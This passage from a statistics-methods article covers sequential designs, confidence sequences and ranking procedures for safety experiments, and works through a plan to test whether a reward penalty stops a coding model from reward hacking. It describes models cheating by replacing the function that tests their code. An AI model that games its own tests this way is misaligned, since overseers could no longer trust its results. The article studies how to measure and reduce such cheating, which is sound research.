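AdaStop can also compare many algorithms at once. It tests the pair with the largest difference, and if that difference crosses the threshold, it treats the two algorithms as different, removes the pair and recalculates the threshold for the remaining pairs. Mathieu and colleagues prove that this controls the family-wise error, which is the probability of at least one false positive across all the comparisons and interim tests. In a simulation with ten algorithms, that probability was 1.8 per cent.

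The proof guarantees that AdaStop will seldom declare two arms different when their scores have exactly the same distribution, however few runs there are. But a safety team usually wants to compare means, and for means the guarantee holds only as batches become very large. Mathieu and colleagues tested this on simulated arms with equal means but differently shaped distributions. When one arm had a single peak and the other had two equal peaks, AdaStop reported a difference up to 9.5 per cent of the time. When the second arm had nine tenths of its runs in one peak and a tenth in another far away, it did so up to about 20 per cent of the time.

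They consider a 20 per cent error rate acceptable for such a hard case, but this is the case safety researchers should worry about. An intervention could replace a little cheating in every run with heavy cheating in one run out of ten, leaving the mean unchanged. Small samples often miss the runs with heavy cheating, so the intervention appears to reduce cheating. Most of the errors probably arise this way.

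AdaStop did well on real runs. Mathieu and colleagues repeatedly drew small studies from the 192 runs each of SAC and TD3 that Colas and colleagues had published. With batches of four and a cap of 20, AdaStop detected the difference between the algorithms 82 per cent of the time and used 12 runs per arm on average. Mathieu and colleagues compare this with the 15 runs that, according to Colas and colleagues, a fixed test needs for 80 per cent power. By that comparison AdaStop saved about a fifth of the runs, or more if 15 is too low, as the sample size formula suggests. However, AdaStop works badly with very small batches, and it had no power with one run per batch and a cap of three.

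They then trained SAC, PPO, TRPO and DDPG, four standard algorithms, on five MuJoCo tasks. On HalfCheetah, five runs each were enough to distinguish SAC from PPO. On Hopper, ten runs each were enough to distinguish SAC from DDPG and TRPO, but the comparison between SAC and PPO was still undecided at the cap of 30 runs. A researcher who fixed the number of runs in advance would have done too many runs on HalfCheetah or too few on Hopper.

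The paper's conclusion that SAC and PPO perform equally on Hopper is too strong. Even a fixed test with 30 runs per arm would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. A claim of equality needs an equivalence test with a margin, as in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), which compares two training methods using runs as the replicates.

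By default, AdaStop can stop early only when it detects a difference, so undecided comparisons use the most runs. An optional rule also lets it stop when a difference is unusually small. On Walker2d, this rule ended the study after 10 runs per algorithm instead of 30 without changing any conclusion, but Mathieu and colleagues have not yet proved guarantees for it.

### Confidence sequences and e-values

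All the designs so far need a maximum number of runs that the team plans in advance. Other methods allow a team to check after every run, with no schedule and no cap. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that satisfies

$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for all } t \ge 1) \ge 0.95.$$

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval has its stated coverage at one sample size chosen beforehand. A 95 per cent confidence sequence covers the true value at all sample sizes simultaneously with 95 per cent probability, so researchers can use the results so far to decide when to stop, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains.

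The corresponding tests use e-values. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the intervention does nothing. It works like the money a team would hold after a series of fair bets, starting with one unit. Suppose the team trains runs in pairs and, before each pair, bets half its money that the treated run will cheat less. Its money grows by half after a win and shrinks by half after a loss. If the intervention does nothing, each bet is a fair coin toss, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A team that reaches 20 can therefore stop and report an effect at the 0.05 level. One divided by the money is a p-value that stays valid whenever the team stops.

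This freedom has a price. The bettor needs eight wins in a row to pass 20 units ($1.5^8 \approx 25.6$), while a one-sided test planned for exactly five pairs reaches p = 0.03 with five wins. For a difference between means, a standard confidence sequence has half-width

$$\frac{\sigma_D}{n}\sqrt{(n+r)\ln\frac{n+r}{r\alpha^2}},$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the difference between one treated and one untreated run, and $r$ is a constant that the team chooses in advance. The table uses $r = 1.8$, which suits studies of about 15 runs per arm. It assumes a known standard deviation of 5 points in each arm and independent runs.

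| Runs per arm | Half-width, one planned look | Half-width, six looks (Pocock) | Half-width, confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

With 5 to 30 runs, the confidence sequence is 55 to 61 per cent wider than the fixed interval, and matching the fixed interval's width takes about 2.4 times as many runs. Estimating the standard deviation from the same few runs would widen the confidence sequence further. A team that trains in batches of five doesn't need to check the results after every run, so a group sequential design is the better choice at this scale.

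*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) argues that a sequential test need not have less power than a fixed-size one. Its method takes any test planned for $N$ observations and, at each earlier point, calculates the probability that this test will reject if the remaining data come from an intervention with no effect. The resulting sequential test is valid at any time and equals the original test at $N$. If the difference is 3 standard errors after 14 of 21 runs per arm, that probability is about 80 per cent. To stop there, however, the team must draw a random number and report an effect 80 per cent of the time. Few researchers would let a random draw decide their conclusion, and without it the team has to continue until the test's result is certain.

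Recent applications in machine learning mostly test finished models. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a betting scheme of this kind to estimate a language model's score from part of a question set, and stops when the estimate is precise enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar, and warns that the simplified version of its algorithm isn't a valid confidence sequence in general. Both count questions instead of runs, so they shorten evaluation but not training. The mathematics in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) fits training experiments better, because its unit is a whole cluster of related measurements, such as a run with all its test answers.

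Some teams plan extra runs without a formal sequential test. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how AI agents maintain their memories, preregistered five seeds for its main comparisons and eight for another pair of conditions, with the option to extend the eight to eleven for precision. Adding seeds because an interval is wide is much less risky than adding them because a p-value is disappointing, since the width alone gives little information about which arm is ahead.

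### Choosing among many interventions

A team with a dozen candidate interventions often wants to know which one to develop further. Simulation researchers call this problem ranking and selection. Unlike a hypothesis test, which limits the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, a selection procedure limits the chance of picking the wrong candidate.

In the indifference-zone approach, the team sets a threshold $\delta$ below which differences are too small to matter. The procedure guarantees, say, a 95 per cent chance of choosing the best candidate if it beats the others by at least $\delta$. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) describes Rinott's two-stage procedure, which trains $n_0$ runs of each candidate, estimates the variance $S_i^2$, and then adds runs until each candidate has at least $h^2S_i^2/\delta^2$, where $h$ is a constant from tables. The procedure doesn't drop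 clearly bad candidates early, so they also get their full number of runs.

Kim and Nelson's procedure (2001) drops them along the way. After $r$ runs of each surviving candidate, it eliminates any that trails another by more than

$$W(r) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\delta}{2r}\left(\frac{h^2S^2}{\delta^2} - r\right)\right\},$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two candidates, estimated from the first $n_0$ runs, and $h$ is a different constant from Rinott's. For six interventions, $\delta = 5$ points, a standard deviation of 5 points and ten initial runs, the procedure drops any intervention that trails by more than 3.7 points after 10 runs and by more than 0.6 after 20. It finishes by 25 runs at the latest. With only five initial runs, the cap rises to 49, because the procedure has to allow for a poor estimate of the variance.

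Commercial simulation software includes the procedure, but *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion* (2021) notes that the procedure tends to take many more observations than it needs. In *Ranking and Selection* (2014), a later version called KN++ needed far more simulations than a Bayesian procedure, even with an indifference zone ten times as wide. According to *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015), another newer method also uses fewer samples in practice, especially with many candidates.

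Optimal computing budget allocation starts from a fixed budget instead of a promised error rate. It gives more runs to candidates that are noisy or close to the leader. For two candidates that trail the leader by $d_i$ and $d_j$, the ratio of runs is

$$\frac{n_i}{n_j} = \left(\frac{\sigma_i/d_i}{\sigma_j/d_j}\right)^2.$$

If noise is equal, a candidate 2 points behind the leader gets 25 times as many runs as one 10 points behind. This is efficient when the gaps are known, but after five runs per candidate the measured gaps are mostly noise, and a good intervention with unlucky early results may never get more runs. The method was designed for simulations that take seconds.

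A selection procedure always produces a winner, even when none of the candidates works. If six interventions have no effect and each has five runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the one with the highest average score will typically appear about 2.8 points better than the true average. The team should therefore compare the winner with an untreated arm on new seeds before claiming that it works.

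### Using shared seeds in a sequential design

If shared seeds make the arms' outcomes positively correlated, they reduce the runs needed for selection as well as for testing. The cap in Kim and Nelson's procedure is proportional to the variance of the difference between candidates, so a correlation of 0.5 between candidates' outcomes on the same seed would lower the cap from 25 runs to about 12. Shared seeds still work after a candidate is dropped, because the remaining candidates continue together on new ones.

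If runs come in correlated pairs, AdaStop should be changed to swap labels only within pairs, because its reshuffling treats all ten runs in a batch as interchangeable. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses this within-pair test in a fixed design, trying every combination of signs for the paired differences. The test requires that the two runs in a pair be interchangeable when the intervention does nothing, or that the differences be symmetric around zero, both of which are stronger conditions than equal means.

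Swapping within pairs also leaves fewer combinations. Five pairs allow only 32, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.06 and the study can't stop after the first batch of five. With ten pairs, the smallest p-value is 0.002, which is low enough for most schedules.

### Stopping a run is not stopping the study

All these methods are for deciding whether to train more runs. Stopping individual runs early is a separate decision and much riskier in a safety experiment, because reward hacking may appear only after many training steps.

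Suppose that 60 per cent of runs in each arm eventually hack, between steps 50 and 100 without the intervention and between steps 150 and 200 with it. To save compute, a team ends every run that is still clean at step 120 and records it as clean. The team finds 60 per cent hacking without the intervention and none with it, although the intervention only delays hacking. If the team instead records those runs as censored at step 120, its estimates are correct up to that step, but it learns nothing about later steps. Ending only the clean runs that look safest is worse, because the remaining runs are no longer typical of their arm.

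The same bias can enter through an interim look. Hacking can be detected at step 60, but a run counts as clean only when it finishes at step 400. If the team tests whatever results are available on a given day, hacking runs will be overrepresented, especially in the arm where hacking appears earlier. Each look should therefore use only batches in which every run has finished or has failed for a technical reason unrelated to the arm.

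### When the runs finish together

Sequential designs save most when results arrive quickly compared with the rate at which new runs start, a condition that Stata gives for clinical trials. On a large cluster, the opposite is often true. If a team can train all 42 runs of the fixed design at once, it has the answer in the time one run takes. The O'Brien–Fleming schedule would use about 20 per cent less compute if the effect is real, but would take 2.4 times as long on average. That delay is easy to accept for the three-hour runs in Wong and colleagues' first benchmark, but many teams would rather pay for the extra compute when runs take weeks.

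A team can start the next batch before it has analysed the last one, but then some runs will still be training when the study crosses its threshold. Ciolino and colleagues describe a stroke trial with the same problem, which stopped when 174 of its 690 planned patients had completed follow-up and 221 had enrolled. The investigators included all 221 in the final analysis, and the estimated effect hardly changed. *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses* compares several ways of handling late results and finds that, with O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds, they have nearly the same power and expected sample size. Whichever method the team uses, stopping early saves less compute when unfinished runs have already used some of it and the rest is committed. If the team cancels unfinished runs, it should cancel all of them in both arms, without checking which ones have begun to hack.

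## A worked design for testing a reward hacking intervention

Suppose a team wants to know whether a reward penalty makes a 4-billion-parameter coding model cheat less without making it worse at coding. The team would adopt the penalty if cheating fell by at least 15 percentage points and the share of problems solved honestly fell by no more than 3 points. The model trains with GRPO for 200 steps in the environment from *Steering RL Training*, where it can cheat by replacing the function that tests its code. Each run takes three hours on four H200 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours.

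The plan assumes that cheating rates in each arm have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs. An arm would have that spread if one run in five ended at 50 per cent cheating and the rest at zero, which resembles the results for the weaker monitors in that benchmark. This figure and the others marked as assumed below are placeholders until the pilot provides estimates.

The 15 points are the smallest effect the team wants to detect, not a forecast. In the benchmark, a penalty based on a perfect monitor cut cheating from about 79 per cent to almost nothing, and a few runs would be enough to detect an effect that large. The team needs the larger plan because its own monitor makes mistakes and may reduce cheating by much less.

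### What to write down before training

The safety endpoint is the share of answers at step 200, on a fixed set of test problems, that pass the model's own version of the tests but fail the real ones. In *Steering RL Training*, 14 per cent of the unprotected models' answers solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. The team has to decide in advance how to count such answers, and here they count as attempted cheating, a secondary endpoint. The test prompts should vary the name of the test function, as the benchmark's did, so that memorising one name can't raise or lower a model's score.

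The plan must also specify which checkpoint to evaluate. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents train language models, reports mathematics scores for one agent's models over three seeds. The scores averaged 58.7 with a standard deviation of 5.6 at the final checkpoint, and 61.0 with a standard deviation of 1.7 at the checkpoint that did best on a proxy test. Choosing between these checkpoints after seeing the results could change both the estimated effect and its apparent precision.

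The capability endpoint is the share of problems solved in a version of the environment without the loophole. The untreated arm is a weak baseline for this endpoint because, in some unprotected runs of the benchmark, correct answers became rarer towards the end as the model shifted to pure cheating. A penalised model could therefore match the untreated models and still have learned less than it should. Ten extra training runs without the loophole would provide a stricter baseline and take another 120 GPU-hours.

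A run counts as collapsed if its final model solves less than half as many problems as the starting model. Collapsed models hardly cheat, and the capability endpoint can miss them. If models normally solve 20 per cent of problems, as assumed here, one complete collapse among 28 runs lowers the arm's average by only 0.7 points. The main analysis therefore scores a collapsed run as if it had cheated on every problem, and a second analysis uses its measured cheating rate.

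Krishnamachari advises researchers to fix exclusion rules before running anything, never to exclude a run because of its outcome, and to treat crashes as possible results. In this plan, the team restarts a run from the same seed if a machine fails. If a run stops because training diverged, the team keeps it in the analysis and classifies it as collapsed.

The test compares one number per run. Both arms use the same seeds, and the team analyses the differences within pairs. If sharing seeds doesn't reduce the variance of those differences, a paired test with about 28 pairs gives a confidence interval only 2 per cent wider than an unpaired test would. The team can therefore choose the paired test without waiting for the pilot.

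### The pilot

The pilot trains both arms on ten shared seeds, which takes 20 runs and 240 GPU-hours. The team should first train one throwaway pair of runs to check that changing the seed changes the model, because a bug that ignores the seed could be mistaken for perfect stability. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) describes such a bug, in which the software never passed the seed to the program that ordered the training data. Several preference-training methods gave identical results on all three seeds, and one model scored exactly 51.18 per cent each time. After the researchers fixed the bug and retrained, the standard deviations at that model size ranged from 0.22 to more than 1.7 points.

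Each pilot model then takes the whole test three times. Assuming 120 problems and ten answers to each, evaluation noise gives the measured cheating rate a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. This is negligible compared with the standard deviation of 20 points between runs, so repeating the test would not reduce the number of runs needed.

Repeated tests matter more for capability. If solve rates vary by 1 point between seeds and the test adds 1.2 points of noise, more than half of the measured variance comes from the test. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical RL runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. Their scores varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks, and the paper attributes most of this to evaluation noise. That explanation is plausible, but it is partly inferred from the size of the benchmarks, because only one of the three runs had a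 repeat evaluation.

Twenty runs still give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the pooled estimate is 20 points, its 95 per cent interval runs from 15 to 30, and the number of runs needed per arm could be anywhere from 16 to about 60. The seed correlation is even less certain, since an estimate of 0.3 from ten pairs is compatible with any value from −0.4 to 0.8.

The team can include the pilot runs in the final analysis, as the first batch of the main experiment, only if it doesn't change the training, the endpoints or the test afterwards. If the scatter is larger than assumed, the team may raise the maximum number of runs, using a rule it wrote down beforehand that ignores the difference between the arms. When outcomes are all or nothing, the scatter depends on how many runs cheat, so the team should first simulate the whole procedure to check its false positive rate.

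### Comparing the designs

The table gives the number of runs needed to detect a true fall of 15 points with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. All the correlations in it are assumed. The figures use the normal approximation; a t-test needs about one more run per arm, or two more pairs in a paired design.

| Design | Assumption | Runs needed | H200-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent seeds | None beyond the 20-point spread | 28 per arm | 672 |
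| Shared seeds | Seed correlation 0 | 28 pairs | 672 |
| Shared seeds | Seed correlation 0.3 | 20 pairs | 480 |
| Branching at step 50 | Correlation 0.3 between branches | 20 pairs | 420 |
| Independent seeds, adjusted for cheating at step 50 | Correlation 0.5 with final cheating | 21 per arm | 504 |
| Independent seeds, three looks | True fall of 15 points | 25 per arm on average, 30 at most | 600 on average, 720 at most |
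| Shared seeds, three looks | Seed correlation 0.3, true fall of 15 points | 17.5 pairs on average, 21 at most | 420 on average, 504 at most |

Branching and the covariate both test a penalty that begins at step 50, because a run has no useful history before then. That is still early enough to study prevention in most runs, since the model typically discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. Branching also saves compute even if the correlation is zero, because each pair trains its first 50 steps only once, so 28 pairs would take 588 GPU-hours instead of 672.

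The reductions in different rows cannot simply be multiplied together, because they may remove the same variance. Suppose that shared seeds, branching and the covariate all work by removing chance variation from the first 50 steps, which accounts for 30 per cent of the variance. Once two branches share those steps, their cheating rates at step 50 are identical, and adjusting for them changes nothing. The experiment still needs 20 pairs. Multiplying separate reductions of 30 per cent for shared seeds, 30 per cent for branching and 25 per cent for the covariate would suggest 11 pairs, which would give only about an even chance of detecting the effect.

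Methods combine well when they affect different quantities. Using more test answers reduces only evaluation noise, so its benefit adds to that of shared seeds. Stopping early doesn't change the variance of any run, but it cuts the average number of runs in the table by about a tenth, whether or not the seeds are correlated.

The best design for this question is three batches of ten shared seeds, with the penalty active from the first step. The team does not have to guess the seed correlation. If the correlation is zero, the plan has about 80 per cent power and uses 25 pairs on average. If it is 0.3, power rises above 90 per cent and the average falls to about 23 pairs. Branching would be better if the team already planned to switch the penalty on partway through training.

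### Does the capability margin need more runs?

The capability test's margin of 3 points is a fifth of the safety test's 15-point effect. If the penalty does no harm, the two tests therefore need the same number of runs when the spread in solve rates is 4 points, a fifth of the spread in cheating rates. The next table applies the same formula to other spreads, both when the penalty does no harm and when it lowers the solve rate by 1 point.

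| Standard deviation of the solve rate between runs | Runs per arm, no true loss | Runs per arm, true loss of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 4 |
| 2 points | 7 | 16 |
| 4 points | 28 | 63 |
| 7 points | 86 | 193 |

(The formula is too optimistic for the smallest numbers, since two runs per arm give hardly any information about the spread.)

Published standard deviations can be smaller or larger than 4 points. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, which used another 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviations of coding scores ranged from 1.7 to 6.9 points depending on the agent and checkpoint, though each was estimated from only three seeds. Thirty pairs are more than enough if the standard deviation is 1.7 points, but at 6.9 points the capability claim would need nearly three times as many runs as the safety claim.

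The team should also expect some real loss in solve rate. In *Steering RL Training*, penalties based on less accurate monitors reduced coding performance, probably because GRPO gives the whole answer one reward, so a penalty discourages harmless code along with the cheating. With a true loss of 1 point, 28 runs per arm are enough only if solve rates vary by less than about 2.7 points.

If the pilot shows more variation than this, the team can add test answers if the extra variation is evaluation noise, or add runs if it isn't. It could also accept a larger loss, but only if it decides to do so before seeing the difference between the arms. The rest of the example assumes a spread of 2 points.

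### Running and analysing the batches

On one machine with four GPUs, a batch of ten pairs takes 60 hours and the whole experiment takes at most seven and a half days. The team randomises the order of the arms within each pair and looks at the results only when every run in the batch has finished. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the team can stop if p is below 0.0005 after ten pairs, 0.014 after 20, or 0.045 after 30. If the assumed spread is right and the seeds are uncorrelated, these thresholds correspond to falls of roughly 31, 16 and 10 points.

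The team stops only when both endpoints have met their criteria. If cheating has crossed its threshold but the interval for the solve rate still extends below −3, the team trains the next batch.

Suppose the first look is inconclusive. After 20 pairs, the average fall is 19 points and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 27. All the results in this example are invented. The standard error is 6 points and the p-value is about 0.005, so the result crosses the threshold for the second look. An interval calculated with this look's stricter threshold runs from a fall of 3 points to a fall of 35. The solve rate is 0.8 points lower, with an interval from −2.5 to +0.9, which lies within the margin.

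The team can conclude that the penalty reduces cheating without an unacceptable loss of capability, but not that it reduces cheating by at least 15 points, because the interval includes much smaller reductions. The plan gave an 80 per cent chance of ruling out zero if the true reduction was 15 points. Ruling out everything below 15 is harder, and would take 63 independent runs per arm even if the true reduction were 25 points. A team that needs to do that would need to plan for that many runs from the start. A team that only has to decide whether to use the penalty can reasonably act on the estimate, though early stopping tends to exaggerate it.

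### When a large model allows only one run per arm

This plan becomes impractical for large models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used 608 H100-hours for each RL run of a 7-billion-parameter model and about 11,300 for each pure-reasoning run of a 32-billion-parameter model. At the larger size, 56 runs would take about 630,000 H100-hours.

A team in this position can measure the standard deviation across runs on small models and use it for the large one. If that figure is 20 points, the interval for the difference extends 55 points either way with one run per arm, and 39 with two. Either design could detect a fall from 79 per cent to zero, but not a fall of 15 points. The calculation also assumes that the large model varies as much as the small ones, which the team can't check with only one large run per arm.

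Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence on whether seed variance at one model size carries over to another. They rewarded competitive programming models for passing tests of limited size, which lets slow brute-force programs earn full reward. They repeated three versions of this reward with three seeds each at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Across seeds, the standard deviation of the share of problems solved was about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points for the smaller model and at most about 0.5 for the larger one. They suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to initial conditions.

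A borrowed figure would then be conservative, but the evidence is thin. With so few runs, chance could produce a twofold difference in standard deviation even when the three rewards are pooled. The two models also differed in developer and earlier training, as well as in size. And the rates of different types of failure, which are often the endpoint for a safety team, varied more than the solve rate did. At 32 billion parameters, the rate at which programs exceeded time or memory limits had standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.3 points under two of the rewards, and the rate of wrong answers and crashes had a standard deviation of 3.3 points under one of them.

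Other results suggest that larger models don't always vary less. The 35-billion-parameter model in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* varied widely in accuracy over three supervised runs. One run fell well below the other two, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. The model sends each token through only some of its parts, and the paper leaves open whether this design amplifies the variation. Feng and colleagues also found that failure disclosure varied widely between runs of their 32-billion-parameter model.

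A team should test whether the spread of its own endpoint across seeds changes with model size, using at least two small sizes from the same model family. With ten seeds at each size, the team can detect only a large change, because the estimated ratio of the two standard deviations is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the spread shows no clear trend, the team should use the largest estimated standard deviation for the big model.

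A published account from researchers at Meta and several universities shows how a well-funded group handles the problem for capability. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted each run's pass rate $R_C$ after compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve,

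$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling that the run approaches, $B$ the steepness of the curve, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. They tested design choices in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones in a single run of 100,000. Three repeat runs gave them an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling, which they could apply to methods that they had run only once. One change in numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond that margin.

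This is a sensible use of a few repeats, but three runs give a poor estimate of the spread, and the margin assumes that every method varies as much as the repeated one. The approach also transfers badly to reward hacking. Pass rates rise smoothly, so the curve predicts the end of a run from its earlier part, but a model that has not yet found a loophole may show no sign that it soon will. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that looked better with little compute did worse with more, and that some choices became unstable only in longer runs. An intervention that works in small runs may likewise fail in larger or longer ones.

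The large run is best reported as a single case, because many test answers can establish precisely how often this model cheats, but not whether the next large run would turn out the same way. Verma similarly accepts one seed for quantities that many measurements within a run can estimate precisely, such as generation speed, but not for a small gain from training or a claim that a method is stable. A fair summary would be that the penalty reduced cheating across 30 pairs of small runs, and that the one large model trained with it cheated on 2 per cent of problems, which is consistent with the small-scale result.

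### What the paper should report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the analysis and to plan the next experiment:

- **Every run.** A table should list each run's seed, arm, batch, cheating rate, solve rate and whether it collapsed. Sixty rows fit in an appendix, and a plot can show all 60 points.
- **Planned and actual numbers.** The paper should state the planned maximum, the number of runs trained, the result at each look and the reason for stopping. It should also list every change to the plan and its date.
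- **Exclusions.** Each excluded or restarted run needs a reason, and the main result should appear with and without the excluded runs. If the team trained 60 models and analysed 57, readers should be able to see what happened to the other three.
- **Intervals over runs.** The main result is the difference between the arms in percentage points, with an interval that treats the run as the unit and allows for the repeated looks. Separate error bars for each arm are a poor substitute, because they leave out whatever the shared seeds cancelled.
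- **The noise.** The standard deviation between runs, the evaluation noise and the seed correlation, each with an interval, would let another team replace the assumed figures in its own plan.
- **The software and the test.** Verma records the versions of the model, the inference software and the evaluation script for each run, because a changed library can look like seed noise. Two evaluations of one of his search agents, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 31 and 23 per cent, and he could not establish which was right.
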